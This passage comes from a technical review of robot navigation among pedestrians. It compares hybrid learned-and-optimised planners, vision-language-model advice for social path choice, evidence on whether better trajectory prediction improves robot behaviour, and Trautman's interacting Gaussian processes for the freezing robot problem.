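Switching gives the learned planner full control for a while. Alternatively, a learned policy can suggest a nearby point to aim for, called a *subgoal*, and an optimiser can compute how to get there within fixed constraints.

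In *Where to go next*, Brito, Everett and colleagues (2021) added a policy trained by reinforcement learning to a model predictive controller (MPC) that planned two seconds ahead. A robot at walking pace covers less than 3 m in that time, so an MPC heading straight for a distant goal reacts late to a crowd. The policy selects a point within the two-second horizon. The MPC then minimises the robot's distance from that point at the end of the horizon plus the effort of steering and accelerating, while keeping a circle around the robot from overlapping the circles around the six nearest agents. It forecasts those agents' movements by assuming constant velocity. The policy takes about 2 milliseconds and the MPC under 20.

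In the main test, 80% of the simulated agents cooperated in avoiding collisions and 20% did not. These are the percentages of runs that failed, over 200 random scenarios:

| Other agents | MPC alone | RL alone | RL alone, trained with realistic acceleration | MPC with learned subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 13% | 17% | 6% | 0% |
| 8 | 22% | 23% | 10% | 0% |
| 10 | 22% | 29% | 13% | 0% |

Having no failures in 200 runs doesn't show that the combined planner never fails, since a method that failed in 1.5% of runs would have about a 5% chance of the same result. The improvement is still large. On successful runs, the combined planner took about two seconds longer than MPC alone, partly because it went round congested areas.

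The column for MPC alone suggests that fixed limits don't ensure safety by themselves. MPC alone had the same rule against overlapping circles as the combined planner, yet in a further test where every agent ran the same software, it collided in 25% to 29% of runs. Such a rule is only as reliable as the forecast it uses. When the MPC can't find a plan that satisfies the rule, the robot slows down and may still be in someone's way. In these simulations, the learned policy improved safety by keeping the robot out of situations where no acceptable plan was left.

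Brito and colleagues rewarded the policy for arriving quickly without collisions, but not for following social conventions. Manivannan (2022), in *Continuously learning where to go next from observing pedestrians*, kept the same division of labour but trained the policy to imitate pedestrians. The robot collects demonstrations by tracking the people around it as it works, so nobody has to drive it. When it moves from a place where people keep right to one where they keep left, it can learn the new habit without losing the old one. Manivannan tested this in simulation and also trained policies on pedestrian movements that a real robot had recorded.

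Developers are still building planners this way. *Hierarchical Learning-Enhanced MPC for Safe Crowd Navigation with Heterogeneous Constraints* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses RL to recommend local goals and an optimiser to enforce the constraints, and includes a test on a real robot. *HiCrowd*, which has run in a museum and at Expo 2025 in Osaka, rewards its policy for choosing points that keep the robot close to a group moving at a similar speed in a similar direction. But its MPC only applies a penalty that rises as the robot gets closer to people, and sets no minimum distance. A system can therefore combine a learned policy with a fixed controller and still have no fixed limit on distance.

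### Learning the costs

A learned model can also change what the planner optimises for. Since 2024, many researchers have used vision-language models for this, because these models have learned a great deal about everyday behaviour and need little or no navigation data. Cai and colleagues classify the ways of connecting them to a robot by what the model supplies: a choice among options, a score, a map labelled with meanings, an intermediate guide such as a waypoint, or the action itself. The model has near-direct control of the robot's movement only when it supplies the action.

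Song, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *VLM-Social-Nav*, used a score. A fast object detector watches for people, doors and gestures. When it finds one, the robot sends a camera image to GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, along with its current motion and a few written rules, such as moving to the right when passing someone. The model has to answer in a fixed form: left, straight or right, and speed up, slow down, keep the same speed or stop. The program turns this into a recommended speed v* and turning rate ω*, and adds a term to the cost function of a dynamic window planner:

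cost = a · Goal + b · Obstacles + c · ( p · |v − v*| + q · |ω − ω*| )

The planner can still reject the advice if following it would bring the robot too close to an obstacle. An engineer can change the rule for a country that keeps left by editing one sentence of the prompt.

Seven participants went through each of four encounters with the robot three times per method. The table compares the dynamic window approach (DWA) with and without the advice. Collisions include runs in which a researcher had to step in to prevent one.

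| Encounter | Collisions in 21 runs, DWA | Collisions in 21 runs, with advice | Rating, DWA | Rating, with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on | 6 | 3 | 3.99 | 4.31 |
| Head-on, person signals stop | 4 | 0 | 3.38 | 4.28 |
| Intersection | 4 | 1 | 3.57 | 4.35 |
| Doorway | 8 | 2 | 3.59 | 4.04 |

Across all four encounters, the advice cut collisions from 22 to 6 in 84 runs. A behaviour-cloned policy trained on SCAND had 37. The advice helped most clearly with the stop signal. The robot obeyed it every time with the advice but never without it, because a laser scanner can't distinguish a raised hand from any other hand.

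The two sets of ratings were fairly close at the doorway because, without advice, the planner often failed to find a path and froze outside the door, which looked much like waiting politely.

In *LISN* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), a vision-language model adjusts a social force planner. About every ten seconds, or when someone gives a new instruction, the model picks a mode based on the scene. The prompt specifies the settings for each mode. For following a person, for example, the weight on people is 2.0 and the weight on the goal is 0.5. The model can also mark areas, such as a zone behind yellow lines, and give them a high penalty. In simulated hospital and warehouse tasks, the system reached the goal while obeying the instruction in 91.3% of runs on average.

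This keeps the learned part small and easy to inspect, since an engineer can read the settings for every mode. But the limits are not completely fixed, because the model can change both the maximum speed and the weight on people. One of the five test instructions is to hurry to a forklift, with permission to ignore safety regulations and signs. A hospital that wanted a speed cap to hold whatever anyone told the robot would have to set it somewhere the model could not change it.

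### Choosing among paths that geometry has cleared

Fang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *From Obstacles to Etiquette*, narrowed the model's job further. It only picks from a short list of paths, all of which a geometric planner has already checked for collisions:

1. The robot tracks people with a camera and laser scanner, and a learned predictor forecasts their movement over the next 2.4 seconds.
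2. The program adds the forecasts to a costmap and finds several routes to the goal, sending each through a different intermediate point so that some are detours.
3. It groups similar routes by Hausdorff distance and keeps between three and six.
4. It draws them on the camera image with numbers. A vision-language model describes each one, picks one and gives a reason.
5. A modified version of ORCA drives the robot along the chosen route. In some encounters it takes on more than ORCA's usual half of the avoidance.

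The model is Qwen-2.5 7B, which is small enough to answer quickly. The team had the much larger GPT-4o choose paths in 4,851 images from SCAND, then trained the small model to give the same kind of answer. They had first asked 54 people to choose among paths drawn on such images. In most scenes, the vision-language model's top two choices matched people's most common choices.

The team tested a Spot robot in four staged scenes, three times each. A person cleaned a glass wall from a ladder, two people talked as they walked, two people took photographs, and several people queued at a vending machine. For each scene, the team marked a zone the robot should stay out of, such as the space between photographer and subject.

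They compared five other systems. GSON uses a vision-language model to identify groups and then avoids them. ViNT is a general navigation model trained on several large datasets, and G-MPC is an MPC that predicts the movement of groups. The others were VLM-Social-Nav and the 2022 RL policy by Liu, Chang and colleagues. These are the average times in two of the scenes:

| System | Ladder: time to goal | Ladder: time in zone | Walking talkers: time to goal | Walking talkers: time in zone |
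|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path selection | 28.5 s | 0 s | 28.5 s | 0 s |
| GSON | 30.4 s | 8.3 s | 38.3 s | 1.4 s |
| VLM-Social-Nav | 32.2 s | 0.7 s | not within 90 s | 0 s |
| 2022 RL policy | 29.1 s | 5.7 s | not within 90 s | 0 s |
| ViNT | 46.2 s | 12.3 s | 47.1 s | 1.4 s |
| G-MPC | 54.6 s | 8.4 s | 68.1 s | 2.6 s |

The path-selection system stayed out of the zones in all four scenes. GSON did badly near the ladder because one person on a ladder isn't a group, and the RL policy hit the ladder.

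When the team showed the model only the first 1.2 m of each path, it chose the same direction as VLM-Social-Nav in 33 of 37 cases. Much of the advantage over VLM-Social-Nav therefore seems to come from showing the model where each option leads. In another test, the team asked a vision-language model to draw a path itself, and it mostly drew a straight line to the goal, ignoring obstacles and people.

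The planner's geometry also ruled out many rude routes, leaving few for the model to choose from. In ten test scenes, 39% of the planner's initial routes cut through a group when it had no forecast of people's movement, compared with 9% when it had the full 2.4-second forecast.

The zeros are weaker evidence than they appear. The designers tested the new system in 12 runs, in scenes they had chosen and with zones they had drawn. They counted a violation of personal space only when the robot came within 0.25 m of a person, about half the width of Hall's intimate zone. They also chose not to rely on surveys after the runs, so nobody knows how the people in the scenes felt about the robot.

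### When the learned part misreads the scene

One objection to a combined system is that the gate is itself a learned model, so the system still depends on a learned model being right. Raj and colleagues trained their gate on the same campus recordings as the cloned policy, so both could err at once in an unfamiliar scene.

Even with an accurate gate, many of the scenarios sent to the cloned policy can be unlike its training data. Suppose move_base would be compliant in 80 of 100 scenarios (the easy ones), and the gate is right 90% of the time for both easy and hard scenarios. It correctly sends 18 of the 20 hard scenarios to the cloned policy and leaves the other two with move_base. It also sends the policy 8 of the 80 easy scenarios, so nearly a third of the scenarios the policy receives are of a kind absent from its training data.

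One reply is to write the switch between planners by hand. *Hybrid Classical/RL Local Planner for Ground Robot Navigation* (2024) uses a rule to switch between the dynamic window approach and an RL planner, so the switch needs no training data. On a Jackal robot, the combination was safer and faster than either planner alone. But it had the faults of whichever planner was active, and the robot still moved jerkily when the RL planner was steering it round an obstacle. A hand-written switch also brings back the difficulty of specifying which situations need social judgement.

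Vision-language models can misread a scene too. In *SocialNav-SUB*, Munje, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked people and models 4,968 multiple-choice questions about 60 crowded SCAND scenes, such as where a pedestrian was heading and whether the robot was giving way. They scored each answer by the share of human respondents who gave the same one. People disagreed so often that always choosing the most popular answer scored only 0.74.

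The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 0.62. A set of hand-written rules that used pedestrians' positions scored 0.64, and one typical person scored 0.60. On questions about social interaction, the model scored 0.66 and the rules 0.71. These models are now well over a year old, and current ones may do better. Still, these scores are a reason not to assume that a model that writes fluently about etiquette can also tell who is walking where. They support designs like Fang and colleagues', in which other software handles the positions and the model judges only what people are doing.

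Fang and colleagues list ways their system can still fail. The model receives a single image, so it can miss the end of a long queue outside the camera's view. When several activities happen at once, it can misjudge which norm matters most. The best path may also be missing from the list it chooses from, in which case it cannot select that path.

### Slow advice

According to Cai and colleagues, vision-language models take from a few hundred milliseconds to several seconds to answer, while a robot among people should update its motion about ten times a second. Song and colleagues' robot waited two to three seconds for each answer. A pedestrian walking at 1.3 m/s covers up to 4 m in that time, so advice to pass on the right could arrive after the robot and the pedestrian have met.

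The usual solution is for the fast planner to keep following the latest advice until more arrives. How well this works depends on how quickly the advice goes out of date. "This is a hospital ward" stays true for minutes, which suits the ten-second cycle used by Chen, Li and colleagues. "Go left of the woman with the pushchair" may be wrong in two seconds. Fang and colleagues deal with this by having the robot plan new paths while the model runs. When the model selects a path, the robot takes the current path closest to it.

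A smaller model also helps, though theirs runs on a data-centre chip that the robot reaches over a network, so Avride's worry about lost connections applies here too. If the connection fails, a combined system can at least continue with its geometric planner, unlike a robot steered directly by a remote model.

### When the parts disagree

Two components can each behave sensibly alone but badly together. A learned policy might put its subgoal in a gap that the optimiser rejects as too narrow, so the robot lingers in front of it. The survey *Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments* (2026) warns that poor high-level decisions can mislead the lower-level controller.

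For learned subgoals, developers can reduce this by training the two parts together. Brito and colleagues ran the real MPC during training instead of an idealised controller, so the policy learned which subgoals the MPC could reach. A 2024 method in the survey goes further by using the controller's collisions and timeouts as feedback for the policy that sets the subgoals. Nobody trains a general vision-language model alongside a particular robot's controller in this way, which is a good reason to offer it only paths that the controller can follow.

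Giving the fixed limits priority settles some of their disagreements with the learned model, and some researchers add a formal safety filter to do this. But most of these limits concern contact, and a robot can be a nuisance without touching anyone. A minimum distance would not have corrected two mistakes that VLM-Social-Nav made in Fang and colleagues' tests. It blocked a pedestrian by stopping and turning on the spot in front of them, and at the vending machine it kept turning right until it got stuck facing an obstacle.

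An engineer could add a rule that hands control to the geometric planner after ten seconds without progress. In the queue, though, that might only replace one failure with another. G-MPC, which uses no language model, took 47 seconds on average to reach its goal there and spent 20 of them in the space where people were queuing.

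## Whether better prediction makes a better-behaved robot

A robot that combines rules with learning still has to predict where people will walk, and a learned model seems the obvious tool for this. *Navigating the Crowd* (Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues, 2026) takes the common view that the effectiveness of model predictive control (MPC) "strongly depends on accurate human motion prediction".

If better prediction makes a robot behave better, putting a more accurate predictor into the same planner should help the robot reach its goal sooner and bother people less. Researchers have tried this on real robots and have had trouble finding an improvement.

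### Constant velocity against the networks

Doubts about learned models began with their accuracy. *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues, 2019) compared neural networks with a model that assumes each person keeps walking at the same speed and in the same direction. It used the two standard datasets, ETH and UCY, which contain 1,950 pedestrians filmed in five places. Each network trained on four of the places and then forecast 4.8 seconds of walking in the fifth. The constant velocity model needed no training and had an average displacement error (ADE) of 0.39 m, while the two best networks that make a single forecast had errors of 0.44 and 0.45 m.

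Social GAN is scored on the closest of 20 forecasts, so Schöller and colleagues added random changes of direction to the constant-velocity forecast and scored the closest of 20 as well. Its error averaged 0.28 m, compared with 0.32 m for Social GAN, although Social GAN had the lower error in three of the five places.

The team then looked for the reason. In most of the recordings people walked across the picture, but outside the hotel they mostly walked up and down it. A simple network that had learned the first pattern was off by 1.59 m at the hotel. Training it on randomly rotated relative movements cut the error to 0.30 m. A longer history of each person's movement made no difference. Even giving the networks the true future positions of a person's 12 nearest neighbours didn't lower the average error.

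So either networks can't learn how people react to one another, or those reactions affect too few paths to change the average. The second possibility matters more for robots. If most recorded pedestrians are walking straight ahead, a dataset average barely measures how well a network predicts the few seconds in which two people settle who goes first, which is when a socially compliant robot needs its forecast.

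Networks have improved since. In Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2025), *TrajEvo*, a recent network called MoFlow has a best-of-20 error of 0.20 m on the same five places, less than half the 0.47 m for constant velocity with random turns. (That second figure is higher than Schöller and colleagues' own, presumably because the two teams prepared the data differently.)

The lead disappeared on overhead recordings that none of the methods had trained on. In one comparison, MoFlow missed by about 17 pixels and constant velocity with random turns by about 16. Another network, EigenTrajectory, did slightly better at 15. The best result, 12, came from a short program that a language model had written and revised by trial and error on the older data. One version mostly extends a person's average recent velocity with some noise, and adds a few curved paths and a check for collisions with neighbours. The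 program is fitted to data, like a learned model, but an engineer can read and edit it like a rule.

Networks also look worse without best-of-20 scoring. In *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving*, Zabolotnii, Muhammad and Muhammad (2024) replayed more than four hours of sensor recordings from a driverless car in Tartu, Estonia. When each method could make only one forecast, constant velocity had an error of 1.61 m, lower than all four networks, which were trained elsewhere and had errors of 1.75 to 2.59 m. With ten forecasts, the best network's error fell to 0.92 m, but a planner must also account for the other nine forecasts. If one of them shows a pedestrian stepping into the road, the car may brake for an unlikely event.

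### One controller, two kinds of forecast

Poddar and colleagues ran Social GAN and a constant-velocity predictor in the same MPC on a self-balancing Honda robot. The robot had a preferred speed of 0.8 m/s and crossed a space of 3.6 by 4.5 m. In the cooperative runs, three people walked naturally between the corners. In the aggressive runs, one person walked straight ahead and left the robot to do all the avoiding. In the distracted runs, one person started across the room and then quickly turned back. Each predictor had 20 cooperative runs, 10 aggressive runs and 10 distracted runs. The table gives the ADE in metres.

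| Walkers | Social GAN, 20 samples | Social GAN, 1 sample | Constant velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0.257 | 0.357 | 0.389 |
| Aggressive | 0.276 | 0.393 | 0.334 |
| Distracted | 0.345 | 0.504 | 0.462 |

With 20 samples, Social GAN was the most accurate predictor every time, but the robot's smallest gap to a person and its time to the goal did not differ significantly between predictors. In the team's earlier simulations, constant velocity was more accurate, probably because simulated people running ORCA often walk in perfectly straight lines. The robot again did about equally well with either predictor.

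Some of Social GAN's advantage may come from how its predictions were scored. The team's plots of error over time use only the sample closest to the actual path, and the averages in the table probably do too, whereas the planner averaged its costs over all 20 samples. With a single sample, Social GAN beat constant velocity only among the cooperative walkers.

The planner also had little need for a long forecast. In simulation, and presumably on the real robot, it compared ten directions and planned only one second ahead, so a straight-line forecast had little time to diverge from a person's actual path.

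Poddar and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that prediction errors were still often close to 1 m, which is large for a room that size, so a predictor might have to be much more accurate before the robot's behaviour changed. The second is that Social GAN forecasts everyone's movement together, including the robot's, so its forecast for the people may no longer hold when the planner chooses a different path for the robot.

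With 10 or 20 runs per predictor, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Participants also told the team informally that the robot felt safer and more comfortable to be around when it used Social GAN, which measurements of distance and time would not show.

### Eighty people and five predictors

Stratton and colleagues' follow-up, the block-tower study, was much larger and included participants' ratings. The six tables stood around a square with 3.5 m sides, and people had to fetch blocks from opposite sides, so they kept crossing each other's paths and the robot's. Forty people took part at the University of Michigan with a Stretch, a slim robot weighing 24.5 kg. Another 40 took part at the LAAS-CNRS laboratory in Toulouse with a PR2, which is twice as wide and weighs 227 kg.

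Every pair did one trial with each of the five predictors, lasting about three and a half minutes on average. One version of the robot ignored people and so made no forecast. The ADEs of the other four were:

| Predictor | Michigan | Toulouse |
|---|---|---|
| People stand still | 1.44 m | 1.25 m |
| Constant velocity | 1.15 m | 0.93 m |
| Human Scene Transformer | 1.20 m | 1.09 m |
| CoHAN (people and robot both give way) | 1.51 m | 0.95 m |

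Constant velocity had the lowest error at both sites. In Michigan, CoHAN did worse than assuming that nobody would move.

In trials where the forecasts were more accurate, the people and the team as a whole visited fewer workstations per second, and participants reported no less discomfort or workload. Slow walkers could explain the lower visit rate without accuracy doing any harm, because they are easier to predict and also build their towers more slowly. Comparing the five versions of the robot avoids that problem, because the researchers decided which version ran in each trial.

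In that comparison, the robot that ignored people gave the highest team productivity, significantly higher than either the transformer or CoHAN. The team score averages the people's rate and the robot's, so a robot that never gives way raises it just by finishing its own errands. People also changed speed least around this robot, and one person said it "seemed more predictable". But they reported more discomfort with it than with the transformer.

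Among the robots that took people into account, the evidence most favors the one using the transformer. Participants walked more smoothly around it than around the robots that assumed people would keep a constant velocity or stand still, and it drew the most positive comments, but discomfort ratings were about the same for all three. Participants took less direct routes with CoHAN than with any other version, and they found it less comfortable than the robots using the two simple predictors.

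The robot's forecast affects people only through how the robot moves. At both sites, people moved faster when the robot took a more roundabout path. In Toulouse, they also felt more discomfort when it drove faster and more directly. All five versions used the same weights for reaching the goal and for keeping out of people's space. Changing those weights might have affected people more than changing the predictor did.

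### Who moved out of the way

CoHAN probably did poorly in Michigan because it assumes that people and the robot share the work of avoiding each other equally. Stratton and colleagues tested this assumption with a measure called *responsibility*, which is each party's share in resolving a collision that would happen if both kept going. Responsibility is positive when a party's movement helps to avoid the collision, negative when it makes the collision more direct, and zero when no collision is coming or the party doesn't change course.

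| Site | Robot toward people | People toward robot |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.032 | −0.041 |
| Toulouse | 0.183 | 0.024 |

People did less to avoid the robot than it did to avoid them. In Michigan, they moved slightly into its path on average. Participants there often ignored the small Stretch and reached round it to place a block, while those in Toulouse more often gave way to the bulky PR2. Size may explain the difference, but the two groups also differed in age and country, and the study can't separate these effects.

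The transformer held up better than CoHAN in Michigan. Stratton and colleagues think this is because its training data included people who didn't cooperate, or didn't cooperate equally. If so, this favors learning, because the recordings captured behavior that CoHAN's hand-written assumption about cooperation got wrong. The constant-velocity model avoided the mistake more simply, by assuming no cooperation at all.

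### Two forecasts with the same error

ADE can also be a poor guide to which forecast a robot needs. Suppose a person is walking at 1 m/s toward a point 2.4 m away, where their path crosses the robot's, and the robot needs three seconds to get across. One forecast has the person walking at 1.4 m/s and another at 0.6 m/s. Each is wrong by 0.4 m/s. Over the usual 12 steps of 0.4 seconds, the average time ahead is 2.6 seconds, so both have an ADE of

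0.4 × 2.6 = 1.04 m

Under the first forecast, the person will reach the crossing after 1.7 seconds, so the robot waits. Under the second, they will reach it after 4 seconds, so the robot sets off and is in the way when they actually arrive at 2.4 seconds.

Stratton and colleagues found this kind of variation in their data. They sorted the forecasts into narrow bands of ADE and measured each forecast's error in predicting people's speed and directness. Within a band, even at low ADE, both errors varied widely.

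ADE also counts every person equally, so a metre of error in predicting someone who is walking away matters as much as a metre for someone about to cross in front of the robot. *Not All Errors Are Made Equal* (2024) instead uses *regret*, which is how much worse the robot's decision turned out than the best one available in hindsight. In simulated driving, the scenes that ADE and regret identified as failures overlapped by only 35%. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) acknowledges that simple error measures are often good enough where there is little interaction, as on a motorway. People interact much more in a hospital corridor at visiting time, so that exception doesn't apply there.

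Most published prediction errors are also measured on recordings, where nobody reacts to the robot. Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) call this the dynamics gap in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* A predictor affects how the vehicle drives, which changes how others respond and therefore the movements it has to predict. In their driving simulator, driving performance did not correlate strongly with error on a fixed dataset, but it did with error measured while the vehicle was driving on that predictor's forecasts. Computing time also mattered, because a predictor's slowness could harm planning more than its accuracy helped.

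This makes the robot results more puzzling, because the dynamics gap can't fully explain them. Both Poddar et al. and Stratton et al. measured prediction error during live runs, with people free to react, and it still didn't predict how well the robot behaved.

### What supporters of learned prediction can reply

The robots in Stratton and colleagues' study could move at no more than 0.3 m/s. At that speed, a robot covers about 1.4 m in 4.8 seconds, while a person walking at an ordinary pace covers the same distance in little more than a second. The robot can hardly get out of anyone's way, however good its forecast, but people can easily step round it. This helps to explain why ignoring people worked so well in the study. It is unlikely to work as well for a 227 kg robot moving at walking pace.

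The room was also hard for the transformer because it had been trained on the Zara recordings, where people walk along an open street, while participants in the study stopped, turned and reached for blocks every few seconds. Stratton and colleagues tried a version trained on JRDB, a dataset recorded from a robot, but pilot participants liked it less.

More important, every forecast in the table was poor. An error of 0.93 m is over a quarter of the width of the room. The study therefore shows that differences among poor forecasts hardly affect people, but not what effect a good forecast would have. I find this reply convincing, though it implies that the networks available to a robot maker may not yet be accurate enough to matter.

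*Model Predictive Control for Crowd Navigation via Learning-Based Trajectory Prediction* reports a more favourable result from a delivery robot with a top speed of 1 m/s. The robot ran the same MPC with a constant-velocity predictor and with a very small network of 5,800 parameters.

| People | Smallest distance, constant velocity | Smallest distance, network | Time, constant velocity | Time, network |
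|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 m | 0.50 m | 18.8 s | 14.8 s |
| 2 | 0.22 m | 0.30 m | 19.8 s | 24.8 s |
| 3 | 0.19 m | 0.26 m | 18.7 s | 21.2 s |

With the network, the robot always kept farther from people. It was faster with one person and slower with two or three. It also changed speed more smoothly with one person and with three.

But these averages come from ten runs per predictor, only three or four for each row. The walkers followed set routes, and the team didn't report what the walkers thought of the robot. Constant velocity's ADE of 1.66 m with a single walker also looks odd, because a straight-line forecast should do well on a set route. Schöller and colleagues warn that the method is sensitive to measurement noise because it calculates velocity from two positions. If noisy tracking caused the error, a simple smoothing filter might have given the robot much of the same benefit.

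What a robot predicts may matter more than how accurately it predicts it. Wang, Mavrogiannis and Steinfeld (2021), in *Group-based Motion Prediction for Navigation in Crowded Environments*, drew one outline around people who were close together and moving alike, and trained a network to forecast how the outline would move. In most of their simulated scenes, the robot kept farther from people than it did when using Social GAN or constant-velocity predictions, but it took longer paths. When the simulated people couldn't react to the robot, it more often ran out of time trying to cross a crowd. Outlining the groups increased the distance even without a forecast, so part of the gain comes from treating a group as a single obstacle, which a written rule can also require.

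Other researchers are trying to improve the forecasts themselves. *Legs Over Arms* (2026) gives a predictor the positions of people's leg joints, which straight-line prediction can't use. On JRDB, adding them cut the error of the predictor's most likely forecast from 0.71 to 0.61 m.

Trepella and colleagues instead put the social force model inside the MPC, so that the robot forecasts how people would react to each path it considers. Their planner beat several others on social measures in simulation. But the simulator, HuNavSim, also moves its pedestrians with a social force model, so this was an easier test than real people would be.

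Constant velocity is a sensible default for a developer choosing a predictor now. It needs no training data, runs fast and can be explained in one line. The planner in *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation*, from August 2026, still uses it for anyone walking in a straight line.

### Telling the robot where people are going

Adding one condition to the block-tower study could do much to settle whether better prediction improves a robot's behaviour. Participants had to build their towers in a fixed order of colours, so the researchers could usually work out which table each person would visit next. Giving the predictor that destination would make its forecasts far better than any network's today. The robot's behaviour with those forecasts would put an upper limit on how much more accurate prediction could improve it.

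Each pair would meet four versions of the robot in random order, one fewer than the five that Stratton and colleagues found people could manage before tiring:

- constant velocity
- a network trained on recordings of this task with the robot in the room
- the forecast with known destinations
- the same forecast with people's speed deliberately set too low, until its ADE matched that of constant velocity

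Half the pairs would meet a robot capped at 0.3 m/s, and the other half would meet one that could reach 1 m/s in a larger room. All versions should make the same number of decisions per second. *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025) argues that a predictor is useful only if it improves what the robot does, and lists suitable measures, including time to goal, deadlocks, clearance and comfort. The experiment should also measure the people's progress with their towers.

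If the robot that knows everyone's destination is no better to work beside than the constant-velocity one, even at 1 m/s, developers of planners like this one should stop trying to improve prediction accuracy and work on the cost function. If it is better only at 1 m/s, the robots' low speed explains the earlier results. If people find the fourth version clearly worse than the constant-velocity one, despite their equal ADE, developers would have good reason to stop choosing predictors by ADE.

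## Why cautious robots stop in crowds, and whether to count on people making way

A robot with an accurate forecast can still get stuck if its planner assumes that people will walk the same paths whatever the robot does. In a dense enough crowd, such a planner rates every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes this as the freezing robot problem. The fault lies in the planner, since people cross the same crowd without much trouble.

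### Two ways to run out of room

One cause is that uncertainty about where a person will be grows with time until the robot has no free path. Suppose a planner's estimate of a person's sideways speed has a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s. The band that contains the person with about 95% probability widens by 0.6 m per second on each side. After two seconds it is 2.4 m wide, the full width of the corridor described at the start of this report. A robot that has to stay out of the band cannot pass, although the person will use only a small part of it.

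Many researchers tried to fix this with more detailed models of how individuals walk. Others capped the forecast's uncertainty at the level of the sensor's error, arguing that the robot will see the person again a moment later and can replan. Both remedies help when the crowd is sparse.

Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argued that better forecasts of individual movement can't prevent freezing in general. Even a planner that knows exactly where everyone will walk treats those paths as fixed and looks for the route with the lowest penalty for length and collisions through the remaining floor. Each extra person takes up some floor and frees none, so the lowest total penalty can rise but never fall. With enough people in a room of fixed size, no acceptable route remains. Uncertainty makes this worse because the planner has to allow more floor for each person. Better forecasts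 therefore raise the density at which the robot freezes, but it still freezes in a dense enough crowd.

In the corridor, two people are enough to block the robot. The gap on each side of the pair is only as wide as the robot, so if the planner correctly predicts that they will stay in the middle, a minimum distance of even 1 cm rules out both sides. With a minimum of 0.2 m, the pair would have to move over by 0.2 m, which most people would do without breaking step. The planner can't find that solution because it treats their paths as fixed.

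The "perfect" forecast in this argument covers only what the pair would do if the robot had no effect on them. A planner with an accurate forecast of how they would respond to each of its possible moves would find the way through. So the argument counts against forecasts that ignore the robot, but leaves open how useful better forecasts of people's reactions would be. Trautman also concluded that uncertainty about each person's movement has little to do with freezing, which is too strong. Even if the pair were already walking along the far wall, an uncertainty band that spread by 0.6 m a second would close the robot's gap after one second.

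### Planning for everyone at once

A planner that treats its forecasts of people's movements as fixed leaves all the avoiding to the robot. A designer could instead forecast how people will make way for whichever path the robot picks. Trautman rejected this approach because it assumes that the robot can control the crowd, which would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous. The thesis treats the robot as one more pedestrian, with everyone adjusting to everyone else.

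The method is called interacting Gaussian processes (IGP). A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole smooth curves, here the paths that someone might walk. Each person has one, and so does the robot. Trautman fitted the four numbers that govern their shape to recorded walks, then multiplied the separate distributions together with an interaction term:

p(all paths) = (1/Z) × Interaction × p(robot's path) × p(person 1's path) × … × p(person n's path)

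Interaction = product of [1 − α · exp(−d²/2h²)] over every pair and every time step

Here d is the distance between the two members of a pair at that time step, h sets how far the repulsion reaches, α is a number between 0.9 and 0.99, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The factor is close to 1 when the two are far apart, so it has almost no effect, but it drops to about 1 − α when they would collide, which makes that combination of paths very improbable.

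Suppose that, before the interaction term, the pair in the corridor have a 60% chance of staying in the middle and a 40% chance of shifting to the far wall. If the robot drives along the near wall, its centre passes 0.6 m from the nearer person's centre in the first case and 1.2 m in the second. With α = 0.99 and h = 0.6 m, the factors are 0.40 and 0.87. Counting only the nearer person, and three time steps at those distances, the weights are

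stay: 0.6 × 0.40³ = 0.04

shift: 0.4 × 0.87³ = 0.26

If the robot drives on, the chance that the pair shift therefore rises from 40% to 87%. The planner searches for the most probable combination of everyone's paths, carries out the first step of the robot's path, then recalculates. The distribution over the robot's possible paths takes its destination into account, which favours driving on over stopping. A planner that used only the most likely forecast for the pair, made separately from the robot's path, would place them in the middle and find no room.

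IGP learns walking paths from data, but a person chose the form of the interaction term and set h from how closely pedestrians pass one another. The Freiburg laboratory later extended this model of cooperation and learned its weights from recordings, which led to the wheelchair that kept going toward two people in a hallway.

### Lunchtime at Caltech

Trautman tested IGP in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology over about three months. A wheeled robot with a sun hat and a tablet for a face had to travel 6 m between the buffet, the pizza station and the soda fountain, at no more than 0.3 m/s. Signs at the entrances warned customers about the robot, but nobody told them how to behave around it. Overhead cameras tracked the customers. The software considered only the five people most likely to collide with the robot, so that it could replan ten times a second.

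The 488 runs compared five ways of controlling it:

- Multi-goal IGP also used learned patterns of where customers went next, such as from the pizza to the soda fountain.
- Basic IGP left those patterns out.
- The non-cooperative planner used the learned destinations but treated each person's likeliest path as fixed.
- The reactive planner drove in a straight line and chose only its speed, looking half a second ahead.
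- Six people took turns to drive the robot by remote control.

Trautman followed the robot on every run. If it came within 1 m of a person or a wall and neither side seemed to be avoiding a collision, Trautman stopped it and counted the run as unsafe. The non-cooperative planner happened to meet more of the densest crowds, so the last column below adjusts for crowding by weighting each planner's results at each density by how often the non-cooperative planner faced that density.

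| Controller | Runs | Unsafe | Unsafe, adjusted for density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-cooperative planner | 126 | 63% | 63% |
| Basic IGP | 89 | 28% | 42% |
| Multi-goal IGP | 108 | 19% | 32% |
| Human operators | 85 | 0% | 0% |

After the adjustment, the non-cooperative planner was unsafe about twice as often as multi-goal IGP. Summaries of the study usually say more than three times as often. The adjusted figure is rough because some of the density groups contain only two or three runs, but the difference is still large. Basic IGP also did better than the non-cooperative planner, although it had less information about where people were heading. In this room, allowing for cooperation seems to have mattered more than forecasting destinations.

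The non-cooperative robot often got into trouble when it crept along the walls to stay out of people's way, because it couldn't steer precisely enough to avoid hitting the walls. In a more open space, the same planner might have taken long detours and needed fewer emergency stops. Trautman designed IGP and made every decision to stop the robot, so an independent replication would be useful.

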